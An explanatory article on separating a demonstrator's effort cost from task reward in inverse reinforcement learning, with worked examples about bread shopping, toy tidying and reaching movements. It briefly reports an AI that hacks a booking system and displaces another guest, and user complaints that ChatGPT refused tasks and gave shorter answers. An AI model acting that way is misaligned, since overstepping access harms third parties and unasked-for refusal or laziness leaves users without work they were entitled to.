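# Separating a demonstrator's effort from the task reward in inverse reinforcement learning

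## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and where effort enters

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number according to how good it is. The machine then searches for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, a learner, usually a program meant to control a robot or advise a user, observes a person (the demonstrator) and looks for a reward function under which that person's behaviour makes sense.

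Suppose Marta buys a loaf of bread every morning. The corner shop beside her house sells ordinary bread, and a bakery at the top of a hill sells better, more expensive bread. Her policy is which shop she habitually goes to. Her reward function is whatever makes one loaf better than the other to her. A robot that had only copied her habit would be useless to her in a new town, but one that had learned how she weighs freshness against price could choose a shop there. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as the difference between asking how an expert acts and asking why.

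Before the problem was called inverse reinforcement learning, Kalman posed it for control engineering in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). The task was to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal, and Kalman solved it for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic loss. Engineers and movement scientists call this inverse optimal control and usually state it in terms of costs to minimise. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into AI in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which aimed to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They found that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) points out that a reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every policy optimal.

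The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) still calls inverse reinforcement learning ill-posed, for the reason Ng and Russell gave. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists have long worked on nearly the same problem, with nearly the same equations, to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price.

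### Feature weights and noisy choices

A few mornings of shopping cannot settle an arbitrary reward function, so modellers restrict its form. A common choice, which Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), adopted for tasks such as driving, is a weighted sum. The designer lists measurable features of each outcome, φ, and the learner looks for feature weights, θ, that express how much each one counts:

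R = θ·φ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + …

Suppose Marta judges a loaf by two features, its freshness on a five-point scale and its price in euros. The corner loaf scores 2 for freshness and costs 1 euro; the bakery loaf scores 4 and costs 3 euros. If her weights are 2 for freshness and −1 for price, the corner loaf is worth 2·2 − 1·1 = 3 and the bakery loaf 2·4 − 1·3 = 5.

The learner also needs an assumption about how behaviour follows from reward, and people do not pick the best option every time. The usual assumption is the Boltzmann model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

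P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(b)), with the sum over all available options b.

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, Marta would buy the bakery loaf with probability e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or about 0.88. With β = 0 she would be equally likely to buy either loaf, and with β = 3 she would buy the bakery loaf more than 99 times in 100. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes how several research groups with different motives arrived at this rule. Researchers have since applied it to comparisons, corrections and presses of a stop button as well as to demonstrations.

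### Effort as a separate term

Now suppose that Marta in fact goes to the corner shop on 73 mornings out of 100. She prefers the bakery's bread. What she dislikes is the hill. A simple way to write this down is to split the demonstrator's utility, U, in two:

U = R − C

Here R is the task reward, meaning how good the outcome is for Marta, regardless of who brings it about. C is the effort cost, which reflects the physical or mental exertion of acting. Suppose the climb is 60 metres and each metre bothers her as much as losing 0.05 units of task reward. The effort weight, λ, is then 0.05, and it converts exertion into units of task reward. C is 0.05 × 60 = 3 for the bakery and 0 for the corner shop, so her utilities are 5 − 3 = 2 and 3 − 0 = 3. The Boltzmann rule with β = 1, now applied to U, gives the corner shop a probability of e³/(e³ + e²), which is 0.73.

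A robot that fetches Marta's bread doesn't get tired, but the trip uses battery charge, wears its parts and takes time from other jobs. If these subtract 0.5 from the value of the bakery trip and nothing from that of the corner shop, the bakery is worth 4.5 and the corner shop 3, so the robot should go up the hill. Marta's C drops out because she is not climbing. Gammelli and colleagues point out more generally that a policy optimal for the expert may not be optimal for an agent with a different body or capabilities. A robot that included C anyway would show inherited laziness by avoiding the hill to spare Marta effort, even though she is at home. Similarly, a household robot might leave toys on the far side of a room because a tired parent did.

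Marta's exertion still counts, however, if she has to walk along with the robot. The framework of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), in which human and robot both receive the human's reward, allows for this. If she climbs the hill for the exercise, the climb also belongs in R, and a robot that spares her the walk deprives her of the exercise she wanted.

The harder problem is that choices reveal U but not its parts. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log odds between two options equal β times the difference in their utilities. Rawat and Rust give the same result for sequences of decisions, where choice probabilities fix only differences in long-run value. If β is 1, Marta's utility difference is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. That could be an effort cost of 3 for the hill minus a 2-unit advantage in bread. It could equally be a 1-unit preference for the corner shop's bread with no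 effort cost. Neither R nor C is identifiable from this evidence, meaning that the observed behaviour does not determine its value.

If a neighbour drives Marta up the hill on some days and she buys the bakery loaf on 88% of them, the log odds of 2 give the difference in R, and the hill must account for the other 3 units. This works only if the lift changes nothing else she cares about, such as whether she has company. More generally, Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that observing an agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies its rewards up to a constant. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the conditions, such as the mass or friction of the objects the demonstrator handles, so that it needs only a few demonstrations. Results of this kind assume that the reward stays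 the same when the conditions change, but an effort penalty often changes with them, since a heavier object takes more work to lift.

### Three ways to treat effort

A modeller can combine effort and task reward in a single reward, leave effort out and treat the demonstrator's shortfall in task reward as random noise, or give effort a separate term.

A single-reward model takes the first course. Suppose the learner uses only freshness and price, and holds the freshness weight at its true value of 2. To make the corner loaf come out better by 1 unit, it must set the price weight to −2.5, when the true weight is −1. This overstates how much Marta cares about price, and a robot with those weights would buy her cheap cheese too. Adding metres climbed as a third feature corrects the price weight, but a robot that maximises this reward would still behave wrongly because it would count every metre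 of hill as a loss.

The inferred reward should sometimes include the demonstrator's effort. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function for Google Maps with 360 million parameters, which engineers fitted to 110 million trips. It reflects travellers' trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. People who follow the recommended routes also have to climb the hills, so the reward should keep its penalty for hills.

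The case is different for a robot, and a well-known guarantee does not help. Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but the policy it produces performs nearly as well as the expert under that unknown reward, because it matches the expert's average feature totals. If the expert's reward includes effort, the guarantee applies to U, and a robot can satisfy it by going up the hill as rarely as Marta does.

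The second option, leaving effort out, is easy to choose without noticing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) assumes that a person giving a demonstration cares about the states the robot passes through and not about the actions needed to reach them. This is reasonable when the robot is easy to move, but when it is hard to move, whatever the person does to save effort looks like error, and β has to account for what the feature weights cannot.

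But noise alone cannot explain why Marta chooses the corner shop on 73% of mornings. Under the Boltzmann rule, the option with the higher reward gets at least half of the choices, whatever β is, so lowering β from 1 to 0 raises the predicted share of corner-shop mornings only from 12% to 50%. Noise scatters her choices, whereas effort pushes them towards the foot of the hill. A learner that keeps the true R ends up at β = 0, where it predicts that Marta chooses at random, and a learner free to revise R will conclude that she likes the corner loaf better. More data strengthen this wrong conclusion. With β at 1, ten mornings that include seven corner loaves are already over nine thousand times more probable under the false reward (corner better by 1) than under the true one (bakery better by 2).

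*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives a similar example. A person can walk to work by three routes, of which B is the best, and takes route A four days in a row. The standard Boltzmann model, with the reward known and fixed, still predicts route B for day five with high confidence, because it treats each day's departure from the best route as an independent random error. Laidlaw and Dragan instead use a probability distribution over whole policies, updated as the person acts, which predicts A. This is enough for prediction, but it does not explain why the person prefers A. A robot would need to know whether the person was avoiding a steep street or choosing a pleasant one.

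How much the noise assumption harms inference depends on the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known systematic biases, such as short-sightedness and optimism, and then inferred their rewards. Treating these people as noisy sometimes gave worse results than keeping the initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, often gave better results than the noise model. Ghosal and colleagues found results more favourable to β. They measured it for each kind of feedback in a calibration phase, in which the person pursues a known reward, and compared the fitted value with a default of 1. The fitted value improved inference for simulated short-sighted people but not for simulated optimists. It also helped in a small study of seven real users, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery interface.

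Neither group simulated an aversion to effort, so extending their findings about other biases to it is an inference. The inference seems safe when effort is large enough to reverse a preference, as it is for Marta, because no value of β can reproduce a reversal. A lower β may be a tolerable approximation when effort only makes people a little careless.

The third treatment keeps C separate so that the robot can discard it. The modeller then has to measure exertion, and either assume λ or find enough variation in the demonstrator's circumstances to estimate it. Some models of people pushing on a robot arm, for example, subtract a penalty on human force. A separate effort term also makes the work people do more informative. Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of an intact vase in a room. Keeping it intact took care, so its survival is evidence about what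 the occupant wants. Dust gathers on it under almost any preferences, so the dust is very weak evidence. By the same reasoning, a morning when Marta climbs the hill is stronger evidence of how much she wants the bread than a morning when she gets a lift.

### Physical effort, mental effort and time

Physical effort is the easiest kind to measure. *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking* (2021) summarises studies which found that people walking on a treadmill at a set speed choose many aspects of their gait to minimise metabolic energy use. The cost terms in such an analysis are still hypotheses that the experimenter picks, and a poor list will distort the result. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven candidate terms for a simple arm reach.

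Mental effort is harder to model because it can affect how a person decides as well as what the person prefers. Someone who saves attention may never notice the better option. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes a simulated driver with limited attention. The best combination of rewards, choice noise and discounting found for 100 of this driver's trajectories still failed to capture the behaviour. It is not clear that subtracting a cost C from each option would have done better. There is also a stronger case for including noise in the model when the effort is mental. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that one justification of the Boltzmann rule treats people as spending energy to find out which option is best, so saving mental effort produces some randomness in their choices.

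Time is a separate cost, and C as defined above does not include it. Waiting in a queue, for example, takes time but hardly any exertion. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2023) use the word "effort" in the title of *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, but they penalize their robot for the time a person spends operating it remotely or rescuing it after a failure. Ghosal and colleagues list both the mental burden and the time of giving feedback among the things their model ignores. Where time matters, U needs another term for it. Reducing one cost can increase the other, as when Marta walks up the hill faster and takes less time but exerts herself more.

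## A constructed case: the toys left on the far side of the room

In this invented example, Pavel tidies the living room every evening after his daughter goes to bed. Three toys lie on the floor: a ball 2 metres from the shelf, a bear 4 metres away and a wooden train 8 metres away. Each toy on the shelf is worth 5 units to him, whoever puts it there. This is the task reward, R. His effort cost, C, is 1 unit for each metre he carries a toy. He shelves a toy if R − C is positive. A robot then starts work in the same house, and its carrying cost is only 0.1 units per metre, in battery charge and wear.

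| Toy | Distance | Net value if Pavel carries it | Net value if the robot carries it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 2 m | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 0.2 = 4.8 |
| Bear | 4 m | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 0.4 = 4.6 |
| Train | 8 m | 5 − 8 = −3 | 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 |

Pavel leaves the train on the floor, and he is right to. The robot should shelve all three toys.

A robot with a single-reward model will not shelve the train. Suppose Pavel's choices follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and over many evenings he shelves the ball 95% of the time, the bear 73% and the train 5%. The model has no term for the effort of carrying, so the learner attributes these frequencies entirely to how much he likes each toy to be on the shelf, and it infers values of 3, 1 and −3. Because the train's value is negative, the robot leaves it on the floor. If a visitor shelves the train, the robot even gains by carrying it back, because returning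 it to the floor is worth 3 and the effort of carrying it is only 0.8, a net gain of 2.2.

How far the mistake spreads depends on how the learner represents the toys. If it stores a value for each toy by name, the robot will ignore the train even when the train is right beside the shelf. If it stores a value for each part of the room, the robot may also leave dirty plates at the far end.

A good fit does not rule this out. Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case where the learner sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. For the train, the rewards are about −3.05 for shelving it and −0.05 for leaving it. This reward reproduces any behaviour perfectly, whatever the reasons behind it, but can still predict wrongly when circumstances change.

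### What the choices fix

Suppose the learner does allow for carrying. It assumes that every toy has the same value V and that every metre takes Pavel the same effort c, and it ignores noise. The bear on the shelf shows that V is more than 4c, and the train on the floor shows that V is less than 8c. The ball adds no information. So V/c lies between 4 and 8 metres, but the choices determine nothing else. A value of 5 with an effort of 1 per metre fits them, and so does a value of 50 with an effort of 10 per metre.

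The ratio is the furthest Pavel would carry a toy, and it may be all the robot needs. If the robot's effort per metre is known to be a tenth of Pavel's, then the robot's limit is between 40 and 80 metres, which covers any living room. The ratio is not enough if the robot's effort is measured in other units, such as the cost of electricity in cents, because Pavel's choices between floor and shelf don't show how many cents a tidy room is worth.

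Noisy choices carry more information. Under the Boltzmann rule, the log odds of shelving a toy at distance d are β(V − cd), which is linear in d. Pavel's log odds fall from 3 at 2 metres to 1 at 4 metres, so βc is 1 per metre, βV is 5, and V/c is exactly 5 metres. The absolute size of V is still unknown, because multiplying V and c by any factor and dividing β by the same factor would produce the same frequencies.

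All of this depends on the toys having equal value. Suppose instead that Pavel keeps the far end of the room as a play area, and that the closer a toy lies to that end, the more he wants it left out. If shelving a toy is worth 5 minus 1 for each metre of distance, and carrying takes him no effort, the three values are again 3, 1 and −3. A learner would see the same frequencies under either explanation, however long it watched him. But if the play-area explanation is true, the train belongs on the floor and the robot should not touch it.

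### Testing with a trolley

Now someone gives Pavel a trolley, which cuts his carrying cost to 0.25 per metre. If he was leaving the train on the floor because of the effort, shelving it is now worth 5 − 0.25 × 8 = 3, and he will do it on about 95% of evenings. If he wants the train in the play area, shelving it is still worth −3, and he will do it on about 5%. Seeing him shelve the train once therefore favours the effort explanation by a factor of e³, or about 20 to 1. Seeing him leave it on the floor once would favour the play-area explanation by the same factor. A learner that started with odds of 5 to 1 for the play-area explanation would, after seeing him shelve the train once, have odds of 4 to 1 for effort. The ball is almost useless for this test because Pavel would nearly always shelve it under either explanation.

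Both explanations may be partly true. Perhaps carrying lowers Pavel's reward by only 0.5 per metre, and a weaker wish for a play area accounts for the rest. The trolley removes three quarters of the carrying penalty, so the net reward for shelving the train would then be exactly 0, and he would shelve it half the time. We can learn little about a mixture from one evening, but over many evenings the share of shelved trains shows how much of the −3 was effort.

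Like Marta's lift up the hill, the trolley must change the effort without changing anything else that matters. If Pavel enjoys pushing it, for example, he may put away a train he would rather have left out. An experimenter with better control can use a machine to change the effort, as in the exoskeleton experiment described later.

Another way to separate effort from goal is to measure the effort independently. A heart-rate monitor could measure how hard the walk is for Pavel, but not how much he minds it. The learner can estimate that second quantity, the effort weight λ, from a task whose goal is known. Suppose Pavel will carry a parcel of the same weight over the same distance for a payment worth just over 8 units, and refuses anything less. His effort penalty for the carry is then about 8, and adding this to the −3 gives a value of 5 for the shelved train. This assumes that carrying bothers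 him as much during a paid errand as it does at the end of a long day.

The learner can also ask Pavel to judge an outcome he doesn't have to produce, for example whether he would be pleased to find the train on the shelf in the morning. Since someone else would have carried it there, his answer should depend on R alone. But people can only judge what they know about. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives the example of a user who approves of a restaurant reservation without knowing that the AI system hacked the booking system and replaced another guest's name. Pavel might likewise say yes to a shelved train without realising that the robot would have to take apart the track his daughter had built around it.

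### Copying laziness and overriding a preference

If Pavel left the train only to save effort and the robot leaves it too, the robot shows inherited laziness and the household loses 4.2 units each evening. If he wanted a play area and the robot shelves the train, it overrides a real preference and the household loses 3.8 units (3 for the misplaced train and 0.8 for the wasted trip). With these numbers, the robot should shelve the train once the probability that Pavel was only saving effort exceeds 3.8/8, or about 48%.

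That near-symmetry comes from the choice of −3, and Pavel's behaviour is weak evidence for that figure. Suppose the train is part of a layout that took his daughter a week to build, and that clearing it away would lower the family's reward by 40. Pavel would then never shelve it. But someone who values shelving it at −3 would also leave it on the floor ten evenings in a row with a probability of about 61%, so ten such evenings favour −40 over −3 by only 1.6 to 1. With a possible loss of 40, the robot should leave the train where it is until it is about 91% sure that effort explains why Pavel doesn't shelve it. Waiting another day loses 4.2 units, and the robot can use the day to ask.

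Dragan recalls worrying about a similar case, in which a robot told to clean up a room finds a carefully built house of cards. Current language models can infer that the owner probably cares about the cards. Dragan thinks the difficulty is now getting such knowledge into the objective that the system actually optimises. Such common knowledge would at least give Pavel's robot sensible starting odds that an object was left out on purpose, because people often do this with a half-built railway and seldom with a dirty sock.

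Dragan also recommends that a learner stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a single estimate, but warns that uncertainty does not help when human feedback is systematically biased. The same limit applies here, although Pavel's behaviour is not a mistake. If the learner considers only single-reward hypotheses, it will end up nearly certain that the train belongs on the floor, however unsure it was at first. To avoid this, its hypotheses must include the effort explanation from the start.

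The case is harder when ease is itself what the person wants. Suppose Pavel doesn't mind carrying toys in the evening, because he walks past the shelf on his way to bed, but does mind the morning, when his daughter wants all her toys back at once and he has to carry each one to where she plays. A tidy room overnight is still worth 5 to him, and each metre of the morning trip subtracts 1. The net values are again 3, 1 and −3. The trolley would make the morning trip easier too, so he would start shelving the train, just as the effort explanation predicts.

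Yet a robot that works only in the evening should leave this train where it is. Shelving it would spare Pavel an evening walk he didn't mind, but he would then have to fetch the train in the morning, which he does mind. The trolley shows that effort matters to him, but not which effort or when. To find that out, a learner would have to offer the trolley only in the evening, or ask him. If the robot can also bring the toys back in the morning, it should shelve the train, since its effort for both trips totals 1.6 and the tidy room is worth 5.

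### Which part of the behaviour to discard

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that better prediction alone cannot settle such questions. His "easy goal inference problem" is to find a reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. He considers the problem wide open. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour only allows a system to imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, the system also needs a model of the person's errors and limits, so that it can determine which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano writes. Greater predictive accuracy does not supply this model, because the complete table is equally accurate about both parts.

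A perfect model of Pavel would predict that the train stays on the floor, and a robot that copied the prediction would leave it there. But the table would also contain the evenings with the trolley, so it could show that his reluctance varies with the work involved. In this respect effort is an easier case than most of the failings Christiano has in mind. Nobody has to decide that Pavel is irrational, because C is discarded for the same reason as Marta's climb. Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it would be enough for designing a city or running a company. The morning trip shows that a rule of "discard all effort" can fail even in tidying a room, which looks like a narrow domain.

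*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner cannot work out both the reward and the error model from a single data set by preferring the simplest combination of the two. In Pavel's case, the explanation "he shelves what he wants shelved" is about as simple as any that mentions the effort of carrying.

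### How large the error can be

Skalse and Abate study what happens when the learner's assumption about how rewards produce behaviour is wrong. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), treds an inferred reward as close enough to the true one if both have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, if both rank all policies in the same order. By the first standard, effort does no harm as long as it doesn't change which policies are optimal. If Pavel's toys lay 1, 2 and 3 metres away, R − C would be 4, 3 and 2, and shelving all the toys would be the best policy under both R and R − C.

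The 2024 paper replaces this yes-or-no test with a distance. It removes from each reward function everything that cannot affect the ranking of policies, rescales what remains to the same length, and halves the distance between the results. The resulting value is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

Their first theorem applies directly to effort. Suppose a learner assumes that people follow the Boltzmann model. The learner is certain to infer a reward within distance ε of the truth if and only if the person behaves as the Boltzmann model would with an altered reward, where the alteration never moves any reward by more than ε. A person who dislikes effort behaves as the Boltzmann model would with R − C in place of R, so the error is the distance between R and R − C.

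For Pavel's toys, treated as three separate decisions that come up equally often, this distance is about 0.66. It falls to 0.13 with the toys at 1, 2 and 3 metres. No effort penalty that affects his choices can meet the condition for every task reward, because any such penalty will outweigh the toys if they matter little enough. A guarantee is possible only with prior knowledge that the task matters much more than the effort.

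Skalse and Abate also prove that much smaller mistakes, such as small differences in observed behaviour, can remove the guarantee. A person who shelves the train on 51% of evenings slightly prefers it shelved, and a person who does so on 49% slightly prefers it left. Their behaviour is almost identical, but the distance ignores how strong a preference is, so it counts their opposite preferences as the largest possible error. That error would matter very little for a robot tidying the same room.

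Another result is that the learner has no guarantee of an error below 0.5 if it assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, the number by which a person scales down rewards for each step they lie in the future. For example, a reward could include an extra term that adds 990 on every step that ends with a tidy room and subtracts 1,000 on every step that begins with one. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, these amounts cancel over time and the term has no effect on behaviour. For a person with a factor of 0.98, the term leaves 10 units for each step that ends tidy, which is twice the value of a shelved toy. Both amounts can be scaled up without limit, so even a tiny difference between the two factors can have a large effect. A slightly wrong assumption about what actions lead to, such as how quickly carrying makes a person tired, causes the same kind of failure. A wrong β, by contrast,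 does not harm the inferred ranking.

Discounting matters for effort because Pavel does the work now and enjoys the tidy room later, so a learner can mistake impatience for a dislike of carrying. (A later section covers a model of procrastination.) But Skalse and Abate's negative results are worst cases over an enormous range of reward functions. A learner that allows only a value for each toy and a penalty for each metre cannot represent a term that adds 990 and subtracts 1,000. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards may avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is still among those allowed. Restriction does not help with effort in the same way. The single-reward model of Pavel was already very simple, and it went wrong because it lacked a term.

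### Several demonstrators, several environments

Two lines of work from 2026 look for guarantees under weaker or different assumptions. In the first, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), someone declares an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator gives up by falling short of the best behaviour. The learner then keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. The paper does not model why people fall short, though it lists resource constraints among the possible causes.

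Let v be the value of having the train on the shelf. If the declared limit for Pavel is 0, leaving the train must be optimal, so v cannot be positive and the learner excludes the true value of 5. If the limit is 5, v can be anything up to 5, which allows the true value but also the play area's −3. Suppose Pavel's brother, who likes carrying things, shelves the train whenever he visits, and the learner can safely assume that he gives up at most 1 unit by doing so. Then v must be at least −1, which rules out the play area's −3.

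Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator always narrows the set if they do something the others did not and have a low enough declared limit. They also show that no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal, as long as the group's behaviour covers enough of the possibilities. They give examples in which two standard methods, one based on likelihood and one on rankings, keep a fixed error that their own method avoids. They point out that likelihood methods tend to assign high reward to whatever people do often.

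The approach has a clear advantage in handling effort because the learner does not have to treat Pavel's reluctance as a preference. However, the limit must be neither too low nor so high that it is useless, and setting it at 5 for Pavel requires some idea of how much a shelved train is worth to him. The approach also assumes that the brothers want the room to end up the same way.

The other line of work varies the environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced in the previous section, the learner chooses the conditions for each demonstration. Its main theorem divides the error in a new environment into a part that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and a part that no number of demonstrations reduces, because it comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. In an experiment with 100 random mazes,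 choosing the most informative maze each time did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. An expert who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that nothing else in the maze matters to the expert.

The trolley is a change of environment in this sense, but it also changes Pavel's penalty per metre, which breaks the assumption of a constant reward. The theory can still apply if the learner describes the situation by how tired Pavel is instead of how far he has walked, because the trolley then changes how tired he becomes but not how much he dislikes being tired. If the learner leaves tiredness out, Pavel counts as an imperfect expert, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds an error proportional to his shortfall. That shortfall is 5 of a possible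 15 units each evening.

In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) likewise assume that the environment where people give demonstrations and the one where the system will act share a single reward function. Because many rewards explain the same demonstrations, they first choose one by a convention, such as fixing the average reward in each situation. The two environments can then differ in their dynamics and in how heavily the agent discounts the future. Pavel and his robot, however, share R but not C. Such methods can transfer a reward from Pavel to the robot only after someone has removed the effort term, because even a perfect transfer of R − C would give the robot Pavel's reluctance.

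### Evidence from trained systems

There seems to be no published case of a robot that left work undone because its demonstrator found the work tiring, so the concern that robots could learn laziness from people is based on argument. The nearest evidence comes from robots that copied other human limitations, mostly hesitation and slowness, but these robots imitated actions directly without inferring a reward.

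Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained a low-cost robot arm to put a green ball in a basket, using recordings of a person operating the arm remotely. The recordings began with a median of 2.8 seconds in which the operator had not yet moved. With one training method, Diffusion Policy, the arm hardly ever started moving. Cowling then cut the idle time from every recording and retrained the arm, and it no longer failed to start. This is good evidence that the arm had learned to wait from the operator's waiting, but the operator was not trying to avoid work.

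Pauses in the middle of a task can have a similar effect. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), robots often stalled where the human experts had paused or made only small movements, which the experts typically did because the task required precision.

Robots trained on demonstrations also copy the demonstrator's slowness. *VOLT* (2026) reports that experts usually demonstrate slowly and carefully to avoid mistakes, and that a robot trained directly on their demonstrations can go no faster than they did. With the method in *DemoSpeedup* (2025), which speeds up the demonstrations before training, robots worked up to three times as fast and completed their tasks as reliably as before. This is the case of the robot and the train applied to time, since the human had a reason to go slowly that did not fully apply to the machine. The opposite error is also possible, because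 people also slow down to grasp or insert an object, and a robot that rushed those movements might fail. *VOLT* therefore divides each demonstration into segments that the robot may speed up and segments where it should keep the human's pace. In Christiano's terms, these labels are the error model, and they depend on knowledge of the task that can't be learned from the speed of the recording.

Users have suspected language models of something closer to laziness. In December 2023, Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported complaints that ChatGPT was refusing tasks, and a theory that it had learned from human writing that people work less in December. One developer found that answers were about 5% shorter when the prompt gave the month as December instead of May. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said the change was not intentional. Semafor described the theory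 as unproven, and CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the difference.

Even a reliable difference would not show that the model had copied people's avoidance of effort, because a penalty on long answers during training could also explain it. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave brief answers when users had asked for more. It suggests that developers penalised long answers because early models were too wordy, and may have overcorrected.

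## Reaching for a target: fitting an effort cost to human movement

Roboticists have little direct evidence about how effort shapes demonstrations. Movement scientists have much more, mostly from studies in which people move a hand to a target. This task is well suited to studying effort because the experimenter already knows the goal.

Suppose Lena reaches for a cup. Her hand could travel straight or in a loop, and she could take half a second or five seconds. All these movements end with the cup in her hand, so a reward for holding the cup cannot explain why she picks one over another. Yet people reach in much the same way, moving their hands along nearly straight paths at a speed that rises and falls in a symmetrical bell curve. To explain this regularity, movement scientists add a cost of moving and assume that people choose the movement that reaches the target at the lowest cost.

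### What a movement might cost

Researchers disagree about what the effort cost is. One candidate is jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which is low in smooth movements. Another is torque change, the rate at which the turning forces at the joints change. A third is the sum of the squared control signal, the strength of the commands to the muscles. The fourth is metabolic energy, which researchers estimate from the oxygen and carbon dioxide in a person's breath.

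These costs respond differently to weight and speed. The first three rows below follow from simple mechanics if we treat the arm as a single weight moving along a straight path and use force in place of both torque and the control signal. The last row comes from breathing measurements described later.

| Cost | What it adds up | Effect of doubling the mass | Effect of doubling the duration |
|---|---|---|---|
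| Jerk | squared rate of change of acceleration | none | falls to 1/32 |
| Torque change | squared rate of change of force | 4 times as high | falls to 1/32 |
| Squared control signal | squared force | 4 times as high | falls to 1/8 |
| Metabolic energy | fuel burned | rises | falls for fast reaches, rises for slow ones |

Jerk is hardly an effort cost, because a given movement has the same jerk even with a brick strapped to Lena's wrist. The first three costs are always lower for a slower reach, so if Lena minimised only these, she would take forever. Many models avoid this by fixing the duration in advance.

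Rigoux and Guigon (2012), in *A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control*, let the duration follow from the reward instead. Their simulated person maximises

ρ·r·exp(−T/γ) − ε·(effort of a movement lasting T)

where r is the size of the reward, ρ is how much the person values it, and ε is how much effort bothers them. The product ρ·r plays the part of the task reward, and ε that of the effort weight λ. A slower movement takes less effort but brings a later, and so smaller, reward. The best duration is the compromise between the two. Because the model recalculates this compromise throughout the movement, it also reproduces how people correct a reach, and how much longer they take, when the target jumps after they have started.

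### The best duration for a reach

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight*, use a similar formula from earlier work, which is simple enough to calculate by hand:

J(T) = (α − a·m·T − b·m·dⁱ/T²) / (1 + γT)

J is the utility of a reach that lasts T seconds, α is the reward, m is the mass moved and d is the distance. The term a·m·T is effort that builds up with time, and b·m·dⁱ/T² is the extra effort of hurrying. Dividing by 1 + γT discounts the reward and both effort terms for delay. A larger γ means more impatience here, but less in Rigoux and Guigon's formula.

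Zhang and colleagues set α = 1000, a = 15, b = 100, i = 1.1 and γ = 1, for a reach of 0.12 metres. With a mass of 1 kilogram, chosen for illustration, b·m·dⁱ comes to 9.71, and the formula becomes

J(T) = (1000 − 15T − 9.71/T²) / (1 + T)

| Duration T (seconds) | Total effort | Utility J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 972 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 246 | 629 |
| 0.3 | 112 | 683 |
| 0.4 | 67 | 667 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 636 |
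| 1.0 | 25 | 488 |

A reach of 0.1 seconds uses up almost the whole reward in effort. A reach of one second takes very little effort, but the delay halves its value. The best duration is 0.303 seconds. To find it exactly, set the slope of J to zero, which gives

b·dⁱ·(2/T³ + 3γ/T²) = γ·α/m + a

The reward and the mass appear in this condition only as the ratio α/m, so multiplying both by the same factor does not change the best duration.

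| Reward α | Mass m | α/m | Best duration (seconds) | Utility J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | 1000 | 0.303 | 683 |
| 1000 | 2 | 500 | 0.391 | 619 |
| 2000 | 1 | 2000 | 0.235 | 1,474 |
| 2000 | 2 | 1000 | 0.303 | 1,366 |

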